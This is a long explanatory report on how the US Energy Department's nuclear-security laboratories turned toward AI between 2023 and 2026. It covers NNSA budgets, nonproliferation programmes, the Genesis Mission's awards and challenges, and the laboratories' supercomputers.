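# The shift of US nuclear-security laboratories toward artificial intelligence

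## What do the US nuclear laboratories do, and what would count as a shift toward AI?

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear warhead design. Since about 2023 the department has directed supercomputers, staff and money at these laboratories toward artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the new work uses AI as a tool for science, weapons and detecting nuclear programmes abroad. A smaller part tests whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The same buildings, computers and often the same people serve all of these purposes, so it is hard to tell whether the shift has made AI safer or whether it has reduced US capacity for nonproliferation, meaning the work of keeping nuclear weapons, materials and know-how from spreading to more states and groups.

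### The laboratories and the people who run them

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency, runs the weapons side of the department. Congress created it in 2000, partly because of concerns about security in the weapons complex. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, NNSA maintains the stock of warheads, works against the spread of nuclear weapons, prepares for nuclear terrorism and supplies reactors to the Navy. It oversees eight sites in seven states: three weapons laboratories, four production plants and the former test site in Nevada.

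Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the part of a warhead that explodes. Sandia, with campuses in both states, designs the non-nuclear parts that arm and fire it, and fits the whole weapon to its missile or aircraft. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratories now certify the warheads using small experiments and large computer simulations. They had some of the world's biggest supercomputers for these simulations before anyone wanted such machines for AI.

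Few of the people who do this work are federal employees, because the government owns the sites but contractors run them. A consortium of Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California operates Los Alamos; another, which includes Bechtel and the University of California, operates Livermore; and a Honeywell subsidiary operates Sandia. The three laboratories together had about 35,600 permanent employees in October 2024. NNSA's contractors employ roughly 60,000 people across all its sites, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, while the agency has around 2,000 federal staff, a number Congress caps. The distinction matters for any claim about staffing, because a programme manager leaving Washington and a physicist at Livermore switching to AI involve decisions by different employers.

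Nonproliferation work extends well beyond the three weapons laboratories. Fifteen of the 17 national laboratories appear in the site table of NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, though some would receive very little (SLAC, a particle accelerator laboratory in California, would get $210,000). Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore would receive about 40 per cent of the money. Pacific Northwest in Washington State and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which belong to the department's civilian science office, not NNSA, would together receive another 19 per cent. The largest amount for Pacific Northwest is for securing radioactive sources, and the largest for Oak Ridge is for maintaining rare skills such as uranium enrichment.

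### How money reaches a laboratory

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, with "justification" documents in which the agencies explain what they want and why. The armed services committees then write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and authorises spending but doesn't provide any money. The appropriations committees write the Energy and Water bill, which provides the money. The amounts authorised and provided can differ widely. For fiscal year (FY) 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, NNSA asked for $32.8 billion. The House Armed Services Committee voted to authorise almost exactly that amount, but the House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $27.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

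A request is a proposal, and an enacted sum is what Congress has passed and the president has signed. Enactment often comes late. President Trump signed the FY2026 act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it funded, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its FY2027 bill only on 12 November, six weeks after that fiscal year had begun. Until a budget is enacted, stopgap laws usually keep agencies near the previous year's level. A request is therefore good evidence of what an administration wants, but it doesn't reliably show what funding a laboratory has lost.

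Congress divides NNSA's money into four accounts: weapons, nonproliferation, naval reactors, and federal salaries. NNSA needs legal authority to move money from one account to another. If a supercomputer bought with weapons money is used for AI, the purchase takes nothing directly from nonproliferation. The two compete for money earlier, when the White House and the congressional committees set the size of each account. NNSA has more freedom to move money within an account, so direct trade-offs are easier to make there.

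Headquarters then passes the money to the sites, and timing can distort the figures here too. The nonproliferation site table lists $481 million of the FY2026 money under Washington headquarters, up from $210 million a year earlier. NNSA had probably not yet assigned much of it when it drew up the table, which would understate what several laboratories will receive for FY2026. Nonproliferation money also does not expire at the end of the year. Congress gave the programme for securing radioactive sources more in FY2026 than the administration had requested, and NNSA plans to spend the surplus on FY2027 projects. The programme's FY2027 request is 25 per cent below the FY2026 sum. If NNSA keeps to its plan, the work will shrink by less than that, though the agency is defending its own cut when it makes this argument.

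Companies and other government agencies also pay the laboratories for work, with money that never passes through these accounts. A laboratory and a company can also sign a research agreement under which each contributes its own staff and equipment. The laboratories charge overhead on all of this work and spend part of that overhead on research they choose themselves. Several sources may fund a single machine. The nonproliferation account, for example, is paying $15 million toward Tuolumne, an unclassified supercomputer at Livermore, and the weapons account and a Livermore overhead pool cover the rest. Any single budget line therefore leaves out a good deal of the laboratories' AI spending.

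### What the nonproliferation account pays for

Despite its name, the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account also covers nuclear counterterrorism and emergency response, which were in the weapons account until a reorganisation that began with the FY2016 request (Nikitin 2024, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*). Funding for nonproliferation itself can therefore fall while the account's total stays steady.

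One programme gets rid of material that could be used in a bomb. Norway still has some highly enriched uranium, which has a high enough share of the fissile isotope uranium-235 for use in weapons. NNSA plans to ship a mobile melting plant there and mix the uranium with less enriched material to make it unusable in a weapon. The programme also helps research reactors switch to safer fuel. By the end of FY2025, it had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 reactors and isotope plants.

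A terrorist could use ordinary explosives to scatter caesium, a radioactive metal found in some hospital equipment, and contaminate part of a city, though caesium cannot make a nuclear explosion. Many blood banks have used machines containing caesium to irradiate donated blood, which disables white cells that could attack the patient. Congress told NNSA to rid the country of these machines by the end of 2027, and NNSA had eliminated 389 of 436 by the end of 2025. X-ray machines do the same job and contain no radioactive source to steal. The material-security programme that removes the caesium machines also helps other countries guard nuclear plants and catch smugglers.

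Work on export controls and safeguards is mostly expert paperwork and inspection. Laboratory specialists expect to give technical advice on about 10,000 US export licence applications in FY2027, checking whether a pump, a furnace or a piece of electronics could be used in a weapons programme. They also develop instruments and methods for the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In Iran, the task now is to find out what remains of the nuclear programme after the US strikes.

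Detection research is the largest of these programmes. The laboratories build the sensors that detect nuclear explosions from US satellites, and they run field experiments to learn how a small, concealed underground test would appear in seismic records.

In emergencies, the Nuclear Emergency Support Team sends scientists and technicians from the laboratories to find, assess and help disable nuclear or radiological devices. They also train FBI teams for the same work, map contamination from aircraft, and guard large events such as the 2026 football World Cup. Staff in a research subprogramme alongside the team, Nuclear Threat Science, work out what improvised or stolen weapons could do. NNSA has placed its assessment of AI in the same subprogramme.

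### Three things that people call "AI work"

A weapons designer can train an AI model on the results of a slow physics simulation, then use the model in place of the simulation to try thousands of variants in the time that one used to take. A chemist can do the same with new materials. This use of AI as a tool for science and weapons is the main focus of the Genesis Mission, the programme that a presidential order created in November 2025 to build a national AI platform on the laboratories' computers and data.

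AI can also be a tool for nonproliferation. NNSA's detection researchers plan to train models on data their programmes have gathered to find and describe foreign weapons work. They also plan to use other models to pick out suspicious events in monitoring data faster. The anti-smuggling programme wants to use machine learning in its radiation detectors. If these tools work, they will help nonproliferation, but they won't show whether a commercial chatbot is dangerous.

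AI safety work studies AI systems themselves, to measure or reduce the harm they could do. At NNSA this means finding out what information the most capable models can provide about nuclear and radiological weapons, and how much they would help an adversary. Nikitin found that the FY2025 budget request sought extra money for "red teaming" AI systems, in which experts try to draw harmful information out of them. In the FY2027 request, NNSA goes further and wants to keep a group of nuclear experts who can evaluate new models quickly, at classified levels where necessary.

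Only this last kind of work adds to AI safety directly. A laboratory that uses AI for fusion research may end up with staff who understand how models behave and with secure computers that could later run classified tests, but these add to AI safety only when somebody uses them for that purpose. A figure for "AI at the national laboratories" will therefore overstate the amount of AI safety work, perhaps by a great deal. Even the budget of Nuclear Threat Science is too broad a measure, because it also pays for experiments on explosives and for security assessments of new reactor designs.

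Export controls on advanced chips are harder to classify. NNSA is strengthening the laboratories' expertise in these controls, which some people in AI policy regard as a safety measure. But NNSA says the purpose is to protect American industry and keep the technology from rivals and would-be proliferators, so the work belongs with the other export controls.

### What would show that AI has crowded out nonproliferation

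AI crowds out nonproliferation only if nonproliferation ends up with less than it would otherwise have had, AI receives what nonproliferation lost, and a decision or a shortage links the two. An AI programme can grow in the same year that a nonproliferation programme shrinks without one having caused the other.

Several changes in the FY2027 request resemble a shift toward AI but fail the test. For example, Los Alamos has a facility that recovers plutonium from surplus warheads for disposal. NNSA intends to transfer it to its weapons program, and the laboratory's plutonium-management funding in the nonproliferation account would fall from $57.6 million to $75,000. The loss and the decision are both clear, and the decision follows a presidential order of May 2025. But the transfer doesn't count as a shift toward AI, because the facility will help make new plutonium pits, the cores of warheads.

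The proposed cut to research on nuclear forensics, the tracing of nuclear material to its source, is harder to classify. NNSA wants to reduce this research by 21 per cent and says it has given priority to other research in the same programme, including an upgrade of a classified supercomputer at Oak Ridge. NNSA wants the machine for physics-based models of the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which is nonproliferation work and, as described, not AI. The cut would therefore count as a shift toward AI only if there were evidence that AI projects were taking up the machine's time.

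The emergency team put off training in FY2026 and does not expect to return to full readiness until mid-FY2027. NNSA does not give the reason in its request, so the delay cannot count as evidence for or against a shift toward AI.

The hardest part of showing that AI has crowded out other work is usually establishing what would otherwise have happened. Last year's budget can serve as a baseline, but it may contain a one-off increase, as it does for radioactive sources. NNSA's own forecasts are no more reliable. In its FY2025 request, it expected the weapons account to reach $22.4 billion by FY2029, but two years later it asked for $27.4 billion for FY2027. A good case for crowding out would need more specific evidence, such as managers cancelling a project with approved funds or leaving a post empty in order to staff an AI project.

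AI can also compete for money with other work within nonproliferation. Suppose NNSA paid for an AI detection tool by sending fewer specialists abroad to secure nuclear material. The work of securing material would lose funding, but whether nonproliferation as a whole lost would depend on whether the tool prevented more proliferation than the specialists would have.

The laboratories can run short of people and computer time as well as money. People may matter more than money, because few experts both understand weapon design and hold the necessary clearances, and new funding cannot quickly produce more of them. An expert who spends a month grading a chatbot's answers cannot spend that month working on a smuggled device. Similarly, an hour on a classified machine goes to one job or another, whoever paid for the machine. NNSA already lists among its priorities managing the risk to nuclear security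 work from "competing demands" on its ageing infrastructure, though it does not name AI as one of those demands.

Leaders' attention is the hardest to measure. One rough indicator is what members of Congress ask about. The Congressional Research Service summarised five hearings on NNSA's budget in April and May 2026. Its summaries list plutonium pits as a topic at all five, cuts to nonproliferation money and staff at one, and AI at none. Such summaries leave a lot out, but if nonproliferation got too little attention at those hearings, warhead production is a likelier reason than AI.

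## How did the Energy Department turn its laboratories toward AI between 2023 and 2026?

The laboratories proposed the shift first. In May 2023, senior staff from six of them, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, published *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. The report drew on workshops that more than 1,000 researchers attended in 2022. It called on the department to build foundation models for science, which are large models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It also proposed fast substitutes for slow simulations, and laboratories in which AI chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. The report came with no funding, and the people who recommended the programme would also have run it. Most of its ideas still reappeared in later proposals from two administrations.

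### Safety and science under Biden

President Biden gave the department formal instructions on 30 October 2023, in an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. An executive order directs agencies within existing laws and budgets, and a later president can revoke it. Biden's order covered the whole government and required companies training the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. The Energy Department had to build tools for judging whether AI models could contribute to nuclear, biological and other threats. It also had to promote AI in research by training 500 new researchers by 2025 and creating an office to coordinate AI work across the 17 laboratories. The department opened that office before the end of 2023.

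In July 2024 the department proposed a much larger programme, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). It would prepare the department's scientific data for training AI, build the computers, develop safe and trustworthy models, and put them to use. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill that would have authorised about $12 billion for such work over five years. Congress did not pass it, and FASST never received an appropriation of its own. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that studies science policy, concluded that FASST never got beyond planning.

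### A new president and a new plan

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The House Republican Policy Committee wrote in a memo that the new order was meant to revoke or revise Biden-era provisions that had put burdensome requirements on AI developers. The revocation ended the department's 2023 instructions but did not require it to stop the work, and NNSA kept assessing what information about nuclear weapons people could get from AI models.

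The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, according to the charter for a House Science Committee hearing (2026). The plan aimed to speed up AI innovation, build infrastructure such as data centres, and lead in international AI diplomacy and security. It recommended more investment in AI for science, but as a policy document it could not provide any money. It also kept government tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but presented them as a matter of national security.

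### The money in the 2025 reconciliation law

Congress had already provided some funding. On 4 July 2025 Trump signed Public Law 119-21, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", which Republicans passed through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Press reports and officials often cite two AI sums from this law, $150 million for models and $115 million for NNSA. Both are in the statute, but they have different purposes and remain available for different lengths of time.

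The $150 million is in section 50404, whose text appears in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025). The section requires the energy secretary to use the money to have the laboratories work with industry to clean and structure the department's scientific data so that AI models can learn from it. The secretary must also use it to start "seed efforts" toward self-improving AI models for science and engineering, which researchers will be able to use through an "American science cloud". Congress defined the cloud but not "self-improving", and it did not require testing the models for dangerous abilities. The money was available only until 30 September 2026.

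NNSA's $115 million comes from the last line of a section on nuclear forces that also funds missiles, bombers and warhead factories. The only stated purpose, as reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025), is "accelerating nuclear national security missions through artificial intelligence". NNSA has until 30 September 2029 to commit the money and may divide it between weapons and nonproliferation as it likes. The section gives NNSA about $3.9 billion in all, of which AI received 3 per cent. Congress appropriated these sums on top of the annual budget, so neither came out of the nonproliferation account.

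### The Genesis order and its deadlines

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. He likened it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and gave rise to the laboratories. Under the order, published as the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary runs the mission inside the department, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads it across the government. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, became its director. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) pointed out that this leaves decisions about research goals with political appointees.

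The secretary had 60 days, until late January 2026, to list at least 20 scientific challenges that AI might help solve. Other agencies could then add their own. He had 90 days to identify the available computers and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models and plan how to bring in data from universities, companies and other agencies. A review of robotic laboratories was due after 240 days. By 21 August 2026 (day 270), the department was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. The secretary must report to the president every year on results, users and partnerships.

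Several of these tasks depended on "available appropriations" because the order provided no money. The department published its challenges in February 2026, roughly on schedule. A month before the August deadline, it was promising research teams access to the platform, and in October it committed $30 million over three years to four robotics testbeds at the laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

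The programme's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The department added this goal on the day the order was signed, and it does not appear in the order itself. It is not obvious how anyone would check whether it has been met. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that when the House Science Committee questioned Gil in December 2025, the measures he listed were computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and whether scientists were using them. All of these could improve without any increase in scientific discoveries. In October 2026 the department announced a research initiative on the productivity of science, which may eventually supply a better measure.

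### The platform, the cloud and the model consortium

The order's central piece of infrastructure is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud services, scientific datasets, AI models for particular fields, and automated experiments. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, are meant to coordinate these resources. An agent looking for a new alloy, for instance, might search existing data for candidates, simulate the best ones on a supercomputer, send a few to a robotic laboratory, and use the results to choose the next batch. Gil told the House committee that the department had already built some loops of this kind.

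Brian Spears, a physicist at Livermore and NNSA, has described the design as "federated" and "agent-first". In a federated system, the data and machines stay at their own laboratories, and users reach them through shared interfaces that control access. In *The Genesis Mission*, the abstract for a talk, Spears (2026) gave the programme a second aim besides productivity. He called it "innovation overmatch", meaning the ability to deal with new threats faster than adversaries can.

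Two projects, both of which follow from section 50404, supply the foundations. Four laboratories share $40 million to build the American Science Cloud, which will store and distribute models and data. Argonne, a science laboratory near Chicago, leads the Transformational AI Models Consortium with $30 million. The consortium's teams are to use the department's data and experimental facilities to build the self-improving models that Congress asked for. A notice reproduced in eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models* shows that the department had been planning a public-private consortium of this kind before Trump signed the Genesis order.

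Industry takes part through a separate body, the Genesis Mission Consortium. By July 2026 it included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA are among the members. They are expected to contribute computing power, access to their models or expertise, and in return gain access to the department's data, specialists and facilities. IFP sees a benefit for public science if federal researchers learn from the companies, and a risk that the government will simply hand over data and knowledge.

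The department valued the partners' commitments at more than $800 million in July and at $2.5 billion in November. Little of this resembles money appropriated by Congress. Google's share, for example, is $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens (the units companies use to charge for their models), which laboratories can use to run models but not to pay physicists.

### From 26 challenges to 33

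The 26 challenges published in February 2026 range from particle accelerators to house building. Some have numerical targets, such as using AI to deliver nuclear power plants at least twice as fast and to cut their operating costs by more than half. Others are closer to office work, such as turning decades of paper records on nuclear science into searchable data.

Several of the challenges concern NNSA directly. Its experimental facilities face more demand than they can meet, and the department proposes an AI "operating system" that would schedule experiments, adjust them while they run and compare the results with simulations. Another challenge would use language models to draft safety analyses for nuclear facilities. Both plans include safeguards such as approval steps, audit logs and tests of the AI's output, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for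 energy and national security* (2026). A further challenge, on safeguarding nuclear materials, is plainly nonproliferation work.

IFP supports the programme but thinks 26 goals are far too many, noting that the Manhattan Project had one. It argues that a long list spreads money and attention thinly and makes it hard to explain to Congress what success would look like. It also objects that the department has not said which of two different jobs comes first, building a general platform for scientists or solving particular problems. The March call for proposals made the lack of focus worse by naming 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 goals. IFP recommends choosing a handful of goals with measurable outcomes, in areas where government has an advantage, such as basic science, classified research and the electricity grid.

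IFP acknowledges that shortening the list would be politically difficult. Different laboratories work on different challenges, so some would lose out, and each has members of Congress who want it funded. The order also required at least 20 challenges and invited other agencies to propose more, so the department could not have cut the list to five unless the president changed his instructions.

The department has not answered the criticism directly and has instead expanded the program. By November 2026 the list had grown to 33 challenges and 20 federal agencies were taking part, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright treated the number of good proposals as a reason to expand further. The proposals are some evidence of demand among researchers, but researchers will apply for most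 large grants, and demand does not answer the objection about focus.

### The awards

The first awards came on 10 December 2025, a little over two weeks after the order. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million for the science cloud, the model consortium, 14 robotics projects and 37 projects to prepare data and build models. Zhang found that the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024, under Biden, which helps explain the speed and means that part of the package was existing work under a new name. The reconciliation law provided $150 million for science, so it cannot have paid for even half of the package. The rest came from the department's ordinary appropriations.

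In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. On 22 July it selected 278 projects. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort led by Idaho National Laboratory to apply AI to designing, licensing, building and running nuclear plants. It takes about a fifth of the total funding, leaving an average of less than $1 million for each of the other projects. After selection, the department could still withdraw during negotiations.

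A second round followed on 8 October. Twelve larger "Phase II" projects will share $159 million, about $13 million each, and the department added six smaller ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists a simulated twin of a fusion machine, a database of RNA structures and a system for running particle accelerators among the larger projects. The department counts 297 projects in the first year, although the figures it announced add up to 296. If the July and October sums do not overlap, the two rounds total more than $400 million, well above the $293 million originally offered.

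### What the $5 billion contains

Many reports on Genesis give a much larger figure, $5 billion, which refers to commitments by more than 15 federal agencies. It comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Dahlkamp (2026) described it correctly at the time in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. Horwath (2026), in the *Albuquerque Journal* article *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, incorrectly called Genesis a $5 billion mission of the Energy Department. Skinner (2026), writing for SSTI, a group that follows science funding, incorrectly reported that the 278 July projects would share up to $5 billion.

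The White House did not break down the total, but individual agencies announced some sums at the July summit. Skinner and the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) recorded them.

| Agency | Sum announced | What it covers | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Over $1.5 billion | Over $200 million from FY2026 and over $1.3 billion from FY2027 | AIP |
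| National Science Foundation | $583 million | $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that scientists can program remotely, $83 million for data centres and services, $100 million for datasets | Skinner |
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | The July research awards | AIP |
| NASA | Over $100 million | An estimate for the next few years | AIP |

The identified parts add up to about $2.4 billion, roughly half of the $5 billion total. The Energy Department's July awards make up only a twentieth of the total. The Pentagon promised the largest part, $1.3 billion for FY2027, from a budget that Congress had not yet passed. The total probably excludes the consortium's $800 million, since the White House counted only federal commitments. It probably also excludes a $1 billion partnership with Japan announced in June.

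Much of the $5 billion is also existing research money that agencies have redirected to AI. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The figure therefore greatly overstates the new money for the nuclear laboratories. They do benefit from parts of it that have little to do with nuclear weapons. For example, the Pentagon is developing a computing system for biosecurity with Livermore, at a cost of $30 million in FY2026 and a projected $150 million in FY2027.

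New money has been harder to get. The president's FY2027 request included $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and buy supercomputers, but no funds for Genesis by name. IFP reported that the House had signalled it would not provide the extra money. In June 2026 Gil was seeking larger research appropriations and a bipartisan law that would let Genesis outlast the administration, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reported that he was still asking Congress for money in November. Without new money, the programme depends heavily on budgets that already had other uses, including the laboratories' overhead funds. Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research money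 to Genesis.

### What NNSA did

NNSA responded to the Genesis order within a week by publishing a request for information on 1 December 2025. Agencies use such requests to gather outside ideas before deciding whether to buy anything. NNSA asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks about developing and running AI on classified systems, preparing its data for training, improving models, and forming partnerships. Replies were due by 23 January 2026. In its announcement, NNSA (2025) said it aimed to design nuclear weapons faster and strengthen nonproliferation. It also wanted to work with companies on self-improving models for physics and engineering.

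Later that month Congress limited the AI research that NNSA may fund, in a section of the FY2026 defence authorisation act headed "Appropriate scoping", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. The U.S. Code's *10 USC 6340* (2025) still lets agencies outside the Energy Department use NNSA's laboratories for national-security AI work if they pay the full cost, including utilities and infrastructure, and the work does not interfere with the laboratory's nuclear security mission. Members of Congress evidently thought AI might crowd out other work at these sites.

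In July 2026 the White House announced three challenges for NNSA. The first, shared with the Pentagon, is to use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of nuclear and conventional weapon components. The second is to automate the testing of new materials for the weapons complex. The third is to trace nuclear material, or the debris from a nuclear explosion, to its source more quickly. NNSA wants to cut research in this field, nuclear forensics, in FY2027. The White House did not give a dollar figure for any of the challenges, so it is unclear whether the third would offset any of that cut.

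Los Alamos and Sandia, the two New Mexico laboratories, together lead 13 of the 278 projects in the July awards. Horwath says those projects cover fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Pacific Northwest alone leads 16, according to a headline in AIP's newsletter. The awards are a poor guide to AI in the weapons programme because NNSA can fund classified work from its own accounts without an open competition.

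### From safety to speed

The two administrations planned much the same scientific programme. Both wanted to train models on the laboratories' data, run them on the laboratories' computers and work with industry, and some projects begun under Biden continued under Trump. The stated reason for the work changed most. Biden's order combined support for research with tests for dangerous capabilities, and one of FASST's four parts was developing safe and trustworthy models.

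Trump opened the Genesis order by citing a "race for global technology dominance", and the order does not contain the word "safety". Its security provisions cover classified information, cyberattacks, supply chains and user vetting. These protect the platform from outsiders but do not require anyone to examine what its models could do. LawAI, a legal research group, noted in a commentary that the programme would apply AI and automated laboratories to fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can be used to heal or harm. The group saw the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of that risk.

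Gil argued for speed in his December 2025 testimony, saying that AI could accelerate some work a thousandfold and that an adversary that adopted it first would be a thousand times better, not 10 per cent better. "We just have to act like our lives depend on it," he told the committee. By October 2026 the department had begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its announcements, using the new term for projects on geothermal wells and rare-earth chemistry. AI safety researchers generally reserve that term for systems far more capable than people, and they regard controlling such systems as an unsolved problem.

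## How much of the laboratories' supercomputing now goes to AI?

The Genesis order provided no money for new computers, and Glenn Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputing, concluded that it would redirect existing investments. If so, AI would compete with the machines' existing work. But in the month before the order, the Energy Department had announced six new supercomputers, all suited to AI. Most of the new AI capacity is going to civilian laboratories. The largest machines at the weapons laboratories are still mainly for simulating nuclear weapons, though one of them, Venado at Los Alamos, also runs a commercial AI model.

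### Why the weapons laboratories own such large machines

The weapons laboratories need large computers because they have had to certify warheads without nuclear tests since 1992. Plutonium and explosives change as they age, and designers use simulations to judge whether an altered part would spoil the detonation. They check the simulations against the results of more than 1,000 earlier tests, because a simulation that cannot reproduce a past test is a poor guide to an ageing warhead.

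Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told him that staff can take a simulated weapon, "give it the disease that we want" and blow it up in a thousand different ways. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, recalled that the laboratory's computing in the 1980s was "extremely primitive" and could not replace new tests.

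Supercomputers also go out of date quickly. Grider said that a machine at Los Alamos used to last five or six years and now lasts three to five, and one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The laboratories buy replacements from chipmakers whose biggest customers now want chips for AI, so even a laboratory that wanted only a better simulation machine would probably end up with one that is good at AI.

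### How one machine can do both jobs

A simulation program divides a weapon into a very large number of small cells. It calculates the pressure, temperature and motion of the material in each cell, moves time forward by a tiny step, and repeats. Each step starts from the results of the last, so rounding errors can build up. Programmers usually guard against this by storing each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits.

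Training an AI model also means repeating simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Each step adjusts billions of parameters slightly, using a sample of the data. Sampling already makes each adjustment a little inaccurate, so some extra rounding does limited harm. Developers can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers for much of the work, although an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Shorter numbers need less memory and move around the machine faster, and a chip can process many more of them per second.

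Graphics processors, or GPUs, suit both jobs because they carry out thousands of calculations at once. A chipmaker can put circuits for long and short numbers on the same GPU, but space on the chip is limited, so more of one usually means less of the other. AMD has made different choices for two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility rates each MI355X chip in Lux at 5 petaflops (5 million billion operations a second) for AI training with 8-bit numbers. According to 3DTested's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a USD1 billion deal*, AMD is making a chip for Discovery that favours 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, while a sister version favours shorter numbers.

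The difference also makes advertised speeds hard to compare. Vox reports that Venado runs at about 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion operations a second, and ranks 22nd in the world. Yet El Capitan, Livermore's flagship, became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2024 with about 1.7 exaflops. The ranking is based on 64-bit arithmetic, and Venado's 10 exaflops must refer to the much shorter numbers used in AI. Adding up "AI exaflops" across the laboratories would greatly exaggerate how much computing has moved to AI, since the same chips may be used mainly for physics.

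### The main machines

The first five machines below are at NNSA's weapons laboratories. The other four are at two civilian laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne.

| Machine | Laboratory | Network | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Classified | Weapons simulation | Launched in 2024 |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | Unclassified | Research on a smaller machine of the same design | In use |
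| Venado | Los Alamos | Classified since 2025 | National-security research, including work with an OpenAI model | Installed in 2024 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Classified | Weapons simulation and AI | First part due in late 2026, the rest by 2028 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Unclassified | Basic science and AI | Due in 2027 or 2028 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Unclassified | AI for science | First funded projects due in October 2026 |
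| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Unclassified | Simulation and AI for science | Delivery due in 2028, operation in 2029 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Unclassified | AI for science | Planned for the first half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Unclassified | AI for science | Announced in October 2025 |

El Capitan replaced Oak Ridge's Frontier as the world's fastest supercomputer, according to TechBriefly's *Meet Lux and Discovery AMD's next two billion dollar supercomputers* (2025). AMD helped develop both. El Capitan can train AI models, but NNSA bought it for weapons simulation. Tuolumne is about a tenth the size of El Capitan and gives researchers similar hardware for unclassified work.

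Los Alamos announced two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in October 2025. Mission will replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current machine for weapons simulations, and will run only classified work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vision will have similar AI abilities but will serve unclassified research in fields such as materials, energy and medicine. Both are part of a $370 million Energy Department investment, according to HPE (2025), the company building them. Los Alamos expected both to be operating in 2027 but warned that the funding depended on Congress.

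The schedule has since slipped. In July 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) put full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Starlight, the first part of Mission, was due later in 2026. The laboratory also plans a third machine, Veritas, for research funded from its overhead. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, linked the plans to Genesis in a statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), although the laboratory had announced Mission and Vision a month before Trump signed the Genesis order.

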